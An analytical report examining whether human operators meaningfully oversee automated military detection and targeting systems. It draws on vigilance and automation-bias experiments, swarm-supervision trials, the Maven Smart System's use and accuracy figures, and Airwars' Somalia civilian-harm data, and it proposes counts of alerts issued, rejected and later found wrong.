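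Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system in which a machine classifies each object as a target or not and a person decides whether to engage it. The person combines the machine's classification with separate evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. As the machine improves, sensible people overrule it less often, so its classifications predict their decisions better. In the main example, the person's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero once it is three times as sensitive, even though the person has full authority throughout. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because they don't ensure that the human contributes anything.

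In the model, it makes no difference whether the person is in the loop (must approve an action) or on it (can stop an action), since the information and the power to decide are the same either way. But the model leaves out time. If a ship is three minutes from a cable and the operator does nothing, the system will act unless it needs the operator's approval.

The calculation for the weapon system also rests on several other assumptions:

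- The person is perfectly rational and knows the machine's sensitivity and threshold.
- The person and the machine look at different, unrelated evidence, for example a camera image and a radio signal.
- Neither gets better or worse over time, so there is no learning, fatigue or software update.
- The person and the machine's designers initially agree on how bad each kind of error is.

The second assumption is especially generous for gliders, because an operator ashore may have only the software's label and a short extract of the sound it used, and so have little separate evidence to contribute. Relaxing the last assumption increases the person's share, because someone who would have chosen a very different threshold from the designers' has good reason to rely less on the machine, even a very accurate one.

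Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed a machine's classification of the item. Half the students had an easy version of the task, which made them accurate, and half had a hard one. Every student judged 100 items with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, and the analysis used only the last 50 items with each machine.

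| Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the overall pattern correctly but was far off in one case. Less accurate students with the strong machine should have left nearly everything to it, but they kept overruling it. Their sensitivity with its help was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to copy it. A large human share can be a sign of poor judgement, so a buyer who used it to test for good oversight could end up rewarding operators for interfering.

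The second experiment, with 30 students on the hard version, compared the strong machine's two thresholds. When the threshold suited the students' incentives, the predicted share was again 12% and the measured share was 43%. When the threshold made the machine flag far too much, the predicted share was 73% and the measured share was 85%. As Douer and Meyer had predicted, the students relied less on the machine when its threshold did not suit their incentives.

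Both experiments were much easier than a real watch. The students learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas an operator who dismissed a real submarine might never find out. Four items in ten were defective, compared with one target in 10,000 contacts in the invented example. Douer and Meyer also kept the sessions short to avoid fatigue.

The share is an average over many decisions, so it can't describe a single one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses two other measures for single decisions. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable the decision was given that information. In the paper's example, one object in five is a real target, and the machine flags 69% of targets and 7% of everything else. A flag alone means a 72% chance of a target.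 But the person has seen separate evidence that, taken alone, puts the chance at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, and 79% of the information comes from the person.

The person rejects the alert, and the object turns out to be a target. Rejecting the alert was still clearly the better choice, even when a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, because 92% of objects with the same evidence would have been harmless. In hindsight, though, it looks as if the person ignored a correct warning.

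## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

In models of operator workload, the operator checks the last alert of a watch as carefully as the first. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s. Most of their experiments isolate one part of the job, such as noticing a rare signal, controlling many vehicles at once, or deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation. A surveillance operator may have to do all of these in the same hour.

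### Noticing rare signals

In the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to pay attention, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first experiments on it in 1948.

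Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which participants watched a pointer move round a plain white face, one step every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two hours. The break restored it completely. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews many later experiments that found the same decline. It was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

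In the earlier example of 300 gliders and 303 alerts a day, the operator gets an alert about every five minutes, whereas the pointer that Mackworth's participants watched moved once a second. The decrement is steeper when events come faster, so the operator's attention should hold up better in that respect. But the participants were shown 36 real signals an hour and the operator gets about three a day, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer.

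In many of the experiments, watchers' ability to detect signals held steady, but they became less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were and wanted stronger evidence. An operator who has just dismissed 100 false alerts has the same reason to doubt the next. The ability to detect signals tends to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those where signals are hard to tell from the background, as they are in much sonar work.

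Adding displays has had inconsistent effects. In one experiment with three displays, the decline began with the first signals. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. When a signal could appear in several places, people paid more attention to the places where signals were most likely. That is sensible, but an operator who did the same would be more likely to miss a submarine passing a glider that had reported nothing for the past month.

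Software that raises alerts relieves the operator of most of this watching, but it introduces a new type of mistake, the omission error, in which a person fails to notice a problem because an automated aid did not announce it. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people make such errors. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

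Eighty students each flew eight short flights in a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%.

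The students with the aid relied on it to watch for events even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

The participants could have caught every omission by looking at the gauges, but a glider operator usually has no such check, because contacts that the software didn't flag don't appear on the screen. Telling the operator to stay vigilant would help only where there is a second source to look at, such as a live camera feed or a plot of AIS positions.

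Silent failures were also fairly common in the simulator, and the flights took little more than an hour in total. A laboratory session that short can't reproduce a rate of one real target in 10,000 contacts. Some evidence suggests that people check less when failures are rarer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of automation bias research, which found that people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A navy that buys better software may therefore get less attentive operators, though it could still detect more submarines overall.

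### Running many vehicles at once

Some of the best evidence that one person can direct a large group of vehicles comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It held field exercises with robot swarms at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied whether the work would overload the "swarm commander", the person running the vehicles.

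According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the swarm commander selected a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, and could make small adjustments to it, but did not drive the vehicles. Every ten minutes, commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they felt. In the final exercise, which had more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also used physiological sensors to assess workload.

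In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the workload estimate crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

These exercises are good evidence about assigning tasks, and they make Helsing's and Havoc's claims about that part of the job more believable. But a commander can choose a play without judging whether each of 100 vehicles has correctly identified what it sees, and a completed mission doesn't establish a detection rate. A few minutes of overload may also matter more in surveillance than in these exercises, because a ship near a cable can reach it in that time.

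Another OFFSET team set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes how the team worked up to that number over four years, with exercises about every six months at five urban ranges. The team used lessons from the early exercises to design its interface. A buyer could reasonably ask how much practice of this kind a supplier's own figure is based on.

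The supervisor in a different DARPA competition had a job closer to a surveillance operator's. Teams sent robots underground to find and report objects, and only one person per team could interact with the robots once they had gone in. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed a rigid process for passing the robots' reports to the organisers. At the team's first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The team added ways for the supervisor to step in, including a joystick and manual waypoints.

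The supervisor's workload "increased substantially" as the fleet grew in size and complexity. Small changes to the interface reduced it drastically, so a high workload isn't inevitable. Still, the supervisor had to doubt what the robots reported, and the workload rose with a fleet far smaller than the hundreds Helsing describes.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied monitoring by itself in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 people online to watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. The swarm's size changed between clips, as it would if gliders broke down or joined a patrol.

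Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight and rose when it shrank by eight. After a small reduction, people tended to rate a swarm as more work than they did when its size had not changed, as though some of the earlier effort had carried over. This effect disappeared after large changes. Hunt and colleagues call the effects of small changes modest and present them in graphs without significance tests.

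The participants did not have to decide whether a missing drone mattered or what to do about it. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often flag a real failure, and that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Even so, the experiment suggests that a figure for a steady number of devices may be too optimistic when the number rises suddenly.

### Judging a recommendation

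A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it, or despite better evidence against it. In Skitka's simulator, the aid also gave six wrong instructions, for example reporting that a gauge was in its red zone when it wasn't. Students followed 65% of these instructions even though the gauge on the same screen showed the correct reading, and only one student followed none.

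Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89% of the 100 events, compared with about 84% without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the figures were 94% and 82%. Assuming the same mix of failures and no extra care from the students, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, but a navy worried about one submarine would give some events more weight than others.

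The students' supervision added almost nothing. They averaged 88.67 events right, and the aid would have got 88 right if it had pressed the buttons itself. They corrected between five and six of its 12 mistakes but made about five of their own. Gaube and colleagues set a more demanding standard for good oversight, in which the person corrects the machine's errors and trusts it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either would alone. The students barely met this standard, even though they had perfect instruments to check the aid against.

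Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

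Skitka then tested whether people fail to look at the other instruments or look at them and discount them. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they usually went with whichever source was more reliable. The written story gave them both readings, so this result suggests that the students in the simulator had failed to look at the other instruments.

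People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's output even when it is reliable, a tendency called algorithm aversion. The less accurate students in Douer and Meyer's experiments overruled a machine that was better than they were.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on an image that partly or wholly hid its identifying features. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

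People with some background in AI relied on it more than people with the least or the most. The background score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The statistical model estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with scores in between and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but don't yet know its limits.

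The differences are small, and the top of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time regardless of how the survey described it. It is therefore hard to say how much reliance would have been appropriate.

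Participants' confidence in their own ability had a clearer effect. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This is roughly sensible, but it also means that an overconfident operator may reject useful alerts.

### West Point cadets and the public

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

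Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Young, educated members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate however the survey described the adviser.

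Kahn and colleagues report practically no difference in how often cadets and the public rejected correct advice, at 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. However, the 516 cadet rounds analysed are about as many as one would expect if the analysis covered every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the first answer already agreed with the advice. If so, keeping a correct answer counted as rejecting correct advice. The cadets got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the public, so they probably had fewer wrong answers to change. The two groups could therefore differ in their aversion to AI advice despite the similar totals.

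Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training, which includes AI, probably helped them resist wrong advice, but say they can't prove it. The public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets volunteered through a course that gave them a small amount of extra credit. An experiment that assigned some cadets to the training and others to a different class would be more convincing.

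### When people trust too much or too little

Across these experiments, over-trust was most common when the aid gave a clear message and checking it competed with other work. The simulator students had a continuous joystick task, and those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission and commission errors. Participants no longer preferred the computer when the competing evidence was shown side by side, as in the engine question.

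Under-trust was more common among people who knew little about AI or were confident in their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. A surveillance operator sees the software's false alarms but seldom its misses, so the operator could learn to dismiss alerts and yet have no prompt to check for what the software missed. The same person could easily trust the alerts too little and still assume that nothing is there when the software raises none.

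### Tests of remedies

Mackworth tried several ways to keep watchers alert, and Skitka later tested four remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs in the flight simulator. Students who were told, as usual, that they could check the aid's messages followed 64% of its wrong instructions.

| Remedy | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A half-hour break after 30 minutes | Clock test | Full recovery |
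| An encouraging telephone message after an hour | Clock test | Sharp improvement when it came, but waiting for it lowered performance overall |
| A warning to expect more signals at a certain time | Clock test | No effect |
| Teaching people about omission and commission errors | Simulator | Students followed 43% of wrong instructions; no effect on omissions |
| Telling people that they must check every message | Simulator | No significant effect |
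| The word "Verify" on every message | Simulator | No significant effect |
| A second crew member | Simulator | No significant effect |

Breaks produced the strongest result, but they also have the most obvious drawback, which is that they can require more staff. Staffing one post around the clock already takes four or five people. If each could watch for only half a shift, the navy would need up to twice as many, unless operators did other useful work between turns at the screen.

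Training was the only remedy that worked in the simulator, and it reduced only commission errors. The lesson covered the tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the two types of error that result, and how to avoid them. Students were also told to check every message, but telling them this without the explanation had little effect. Students who had the lesson still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions.

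The second crew member's failure to help is surprising, because navies and armies commonly rely on a second person to check the first one's work. Skitka cites earlier research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. The simulator wasn't an ideal test of a second reviewer, because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do and only the pilot could press the buttons. A reviewer who judged each alert without seeing the first operator's answer might do better, but that arrangement needs its own test.

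Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of research on automation bias, report that explanations of software's output can make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs reduce automation bias most when they get people to engage critically with the output and check it independently. For a sonar alert, that could mean playing the operator the sound before showing the software's label.

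Independent checking also takes time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and check there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it is unclear whether these approaches improve oversight.

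The engine question gives some support for showing operators uncertainty, because people weighed two sources sensibly once they had a reliability figure for each. But it was a written exercise with accurate figures, and participants had no other task. Awais and colleagues found that some ship classifiers give higher confidence to ship types that were not in their training data, so a surveillance screen could mislead an operator who used its figures just as sensibly.

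A general statement that a system has passed its tests affects some people more than others. Horowitz and Kahn found that hearing an AI had undergone extensive testing made little difference to people with low trust in AI, but those with above-average trust relied on it substantially more. The AI's advice was right only about half the time, so the description increased their reliance without giving them a good reason for it. Suppliers' statements that soldiers have "validated" a product could have the same effect.

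Vigilance research gives only indirect support for inserting test alerts, which are fake targets meant to keep operators alert and show whether they would recognise a real one. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent. Those who first trained with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals became rare. Test alerts might therefore keep operators from becoming less willing to treat an alert as real during a long run of false alarms.

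Test alerts would also add to the operator's work. One an hour, at ten minutes each, would add four hours of checking a day to the five and a half that 33 ordinary alerts require. Operators might report more harmless contacts because they would expect more targets. Test alerts would measure only the operator's performance, not the software's detection rate.

### What people say they accept

Opinion surveys are sometimes cited in debates about human oversight, but they measure attitudes rather than how well people supervise automated systems. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

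Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones in every country. The fully autonomous weapon had the least support everywhere, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more likely to support its military use. General opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions lowered support for the autonomous weapon but had little effect on overall support for the six uses.

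These answers may influence what governments feel able to buy. They can't show whether an operator would notice a missed ship or reject a false alert, because the respondents did not supervise a system. Even people who do the job can be wrong about their own behaviour, as the pilots were when they wrote that a fire message alone was not enough.

### From students to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults can stand in for military personnel in their experiment. Fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft with the help of an aid, and the researchers see no reason to expect the public to do it differently. A later experiment with cadets weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as similar members of the public.

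Practice can help with vigilance too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a task for several hundred trials, until it became almost automatic, and then showed no decline in vigilance. A sonar analyst with years of experience might also stay vigilant when listening for familiar sounds. But the wartime radar observers were well trained and still missed submarines, and professional pilots obeyed the false fire warning, so experience probably reduces these errors without eliminating them.

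Error rates in these experiments could be higher or lower than those on a real watch. A student working for course credit has less reason to care than a sailor hunting a submarine, and so may make more errors. But the simulator sessions lasted about an hour and contained frequent events, while a naval operator may watch for much longer, on broken sleep and with almost nothing happening, for an enemy who is trying not to be noticed. These conditions could cause errors that don't occur in short experiments, so there is no simple way to estimate a sailor's error rate from a student's.

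The OFFSET exercises come closer to real conditions, with trained people, real vehicles and bad weather, but they tested how well someone could direct a swarm. The West Point experiment tested judgement, but with cadets and still pictures. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. People in these groups are more likely than cadets to be the ones checking a glider's alerts.

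## What is known from systems in military use

American forces have used the Maven Smart System in war, and officials, journalists and Palantir, the company that builds it, have described it in unusual detail. They have said much more about how many people use it and how fast they can work than about how often its detections are right or how often operators reject them.

### From a yellow box to a strike

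The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, including drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that "Maven" now covers several lines of work. Some teams build computer-vision models that find objects in images. The Maven Smart System shows those detections on a map, together with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

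The screen shows a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. CSIS uses the word "user" for every step, so it is unclear whether the person who checks the box also orders the strike.

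In exercises in late 2023, AI software suggested which targets to attack first and which weapons to use. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg (2024) that it often did worse than people. The software's suggestions may well have improved since then, but CSIS cites no later comparison with human planners.

Palantir has also added large language models. A former Maven technology chief told Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* is the source of much of the public information, that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An operator can check one detection against the image, but checking a pattern drawn from thousands is much harder. So far the model has been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's use. The label obliges military suppliers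 to remove Claude. A replacement could summarise the same detections differently, so it would need testing before operators relied on it.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Much of the time saved comes from merging data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked.

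The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

A reduction that large could be due to automated data gathering rather than careless checking. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By those figures, if software did all the gathering, about 60 people could do the analysis that 2,000 had done. That is still three times the size of the exercise cell, but Cukor's percentages were a rough estimate given in an interview, and the two cells may not have had the same duties.

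A cell's "performance" could mean how many targets it handles or how many it gets right, and a faster cell could handle more targets but get fewer right. Speed was certainly the aim. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET on the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

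In the war with Iran, the pace was much slower than that. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), an average of 14 an hour. On the first day they struck more than 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But these are rates of striking, and planners could have chosen and checked many of the targets weeks earlier. "Helped" could also mean either that the software found a target or that it only displayed one analysts already knew about.

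### Counts of use and measures of accuracy

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO's version reached full operational capability in June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*), which means it met the command's requirements and can run on classified networks.

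These figures are good evidence that armed forces find Maven useful. They don't give the number of operators, because people also use Maven for supplies and budgets, and they don't show whether its detections are correct. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it supports this by describing the interface and cites no test of the judgements.

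The published accuracy figures are older and much less favourable. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. US officials told Bloomberg that accuracy could fall below 30% in desert, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). Manson reports that the first models were sometimes less than 10% accurate in unfamiliar terrain. None of these figures comes with a false alarm rate, and computer vision has improved a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to how Maven performed over Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss that performance with Al-Monitor (2026). It remains unclear whether AI played a part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of that war, according to the Arms Control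 Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The military responds to doubts about accuracy by pointing to human review. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," Moore told Bloomberg, adding that it tends to be "pretty obvious" when something is off. This puts a human in the loop, at least formally, but catching obvious errors does not show how many less obvious ones there were.

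If analysts are still considerably better than the software, they should be overruling it fairly often, and a rejection rate close to zero would suggest that they are approving whatever it shows them. Central Command could calculate that rate from its own logs, provided the logs record rejections.

The Pentagon has few people whose main job is to ask for such numbers. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing Congress's audit agency, reports that the office put in charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. That is a small staff to audit a system whose number of users had roughly doubled by September.

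### Ukraine and the Baltic

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version of Maven to help them find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. The Independent reports mixed results, with the software hindered by things such as snow, dense foliage and decoys. The newspaper doesn't give a detection rate or say who checked the detections or how many people that took.

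Snow and foliage mainly cause misses, while decoys cause false alarms. An enemy can produce as many decoys as it can afford. A human reviewer may not help much, because a good decoy also looks like a tank to a person. Video quality probably also affected the results, as it did when Alblas and colleagues tested a different model on Ukrainian footage.

The closest naval counterpart is Nordic Warden, the British-led system that rates the risk from ships near cables in the Baltic and other northern waters. (Atlantic Net, the Royal Navy's submarine-detection service, is not yet in operation.) In its January 2025 announcement, the British government explained where the warnings come from and which countries receive them, but did not say how many staff review them or how many warnings were correct or false.

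When a ship cuts an undersea cable, the cable stops working, so the damage is noticed, whereas a navy may never learn that a submarine slipped past. Investigators can then check whether the system had warned about the ship, how early, and what the operator did with the warning. Such cases are too rare to give a reliable detection rate, but each one could reveal a particular weakness, such as a badly drawn area of interest.

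False warnings are harder to count. If a patrol boat approaches a suspicious ship and the ship moves away, its crew may have abandoned an attack or may have been doing nothing wrong. A navy could count every such case as a success, which would make the system's precision look excellent.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that found no evidence that Maven's early use had reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. Manson reported that Maven arrived at an American special forces base there in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that month with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces and of the civilians they reportedly killed or injured. The figures are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars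 Data* (2026), which summarises the version The Intercept published.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from the first two rows) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 people. The rise in that rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the rounded figures imply only about nine such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With numbers that small, a difference of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

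The most serious complication is that the rules for strikes also changed, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the new rules and the new software. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Maven arrived nine months later, so the "before" period covers about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser ones.

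The rules probably mattered by themselves. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations in Africa until June 2017, six months before Maven arrived, told The Intercept in 2019 that the change led to strikes that would not previously have gone ahead. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and notes that the number of American strikes Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders cannot compare assisted strikes with unassisted ones. If Maven contributed to only a few of the 153 strikes, it could hardly have changed the totals in either direction.

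The finding of "no evidence" of a reduction is accurate, but the comparison would probably have missed one. If the looser rules had raised deaths per strike by 65% and Maven had then cut them by 20%, the result would be a rise of 32%, almost exactly what Airwars recorded. The same rise would have occurred if the rules had raised deaths by 32% and Maven had made no difference, or if the rules had raised them by less and Maven had made things worse. Still, the study shows that the public record from Somalia does not support the claim that Maven protects civilians, which is a fair point against a company that makes the claim. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply as reported contains no figures.

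Researchers could solve part of this problem by leaving out the months before March 2017 and comparing the nine months of loose rules before Maven arrived with the nine months after. The main rule would then be the same in both periods, but there would be fewer strikes to count, and the other changes would still affect the results.

The death counts are also uncertain. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign from 2007 to 2025, counting only deaths that US forces confirmed or reports that Airwars graded as fair. The study therefore seems to include reports with weaker support. If such reports were more common in the later period, perhaps because local media and human rights groups were paying more attention by 2019, part of the increase could come from better reporting.

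US Africa Command, which carries out the strikes, has always given far lower figures. In 2019 it said it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. It later acknowledged two deaths from a strike in April 2018, and the Airwars page lists five confirmed deaths in all. The command has disputed outside accounts of its targeting standards but has declined to describe those standards for security reasons. Its next commander, General Stephen Townsend, told the Senate in 2019 that the strikes had helped cut car bombings in Mogadishu by a third.

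If five is the true number, it is too small for any comparison. But Amnesty International told The Intercept that none of the 150 people it had interviewed about strikes had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about them, so the command may have missed deaths that a visit would have revealed. Airwars works largely from local reports, some from areas where al-Shabaab, the insurgent group the strikes target, has an interest in what people say. The true figure is probably well above the command's, but nobody can say by how much.

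The study covers Maven from 2017 to 2019, when its models were new and much less accurate. Those models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have worked better there than elsewhere. Even a perfect count therefore couldn't show whether the 2026 version makes strikes safer or more dangerous.

### Alerts issued, rejected and later found wrong

Outsiders could judge oversight much better with three counts: the number of alerts the software issued, the number operators rejected, and the number that later turned out to be wrong. The third count must cover both accepted and rejected alerts. If two units each received 1,000 alerts and rejected 50, for example, the first two counts alone would not show which unit judged its alerts more accurately.

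| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts issued | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Alerts later found wrong | 60 | 400 |
| Wrong alerts that the operators had rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong alerts that the operators had accepted | 15 | 355 |

Both units could report that their operators reject 5% of alerts and are nearly always right to do so, even though Unit A's operators catch three-quarters of the wrong alerts and Unit B's catch about one in nine. The time spent on each alert and the software version would help explain the difference, since a rejection rate might fall because operators had stopped checking or because a new version was better.

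To learn from an alert that proves wrong, a commander has to be able to trace a strike back to it. The US military has part of what it would need to do this. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven until 2026, puts a standard notice on intelligence products that AI generated, but that information doesn't seem to stay with a product when it is used for a strike. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said that Maven had helped identify targets. When The Independent and Airwars later investigated a civilian death in those strikes, Central Command said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

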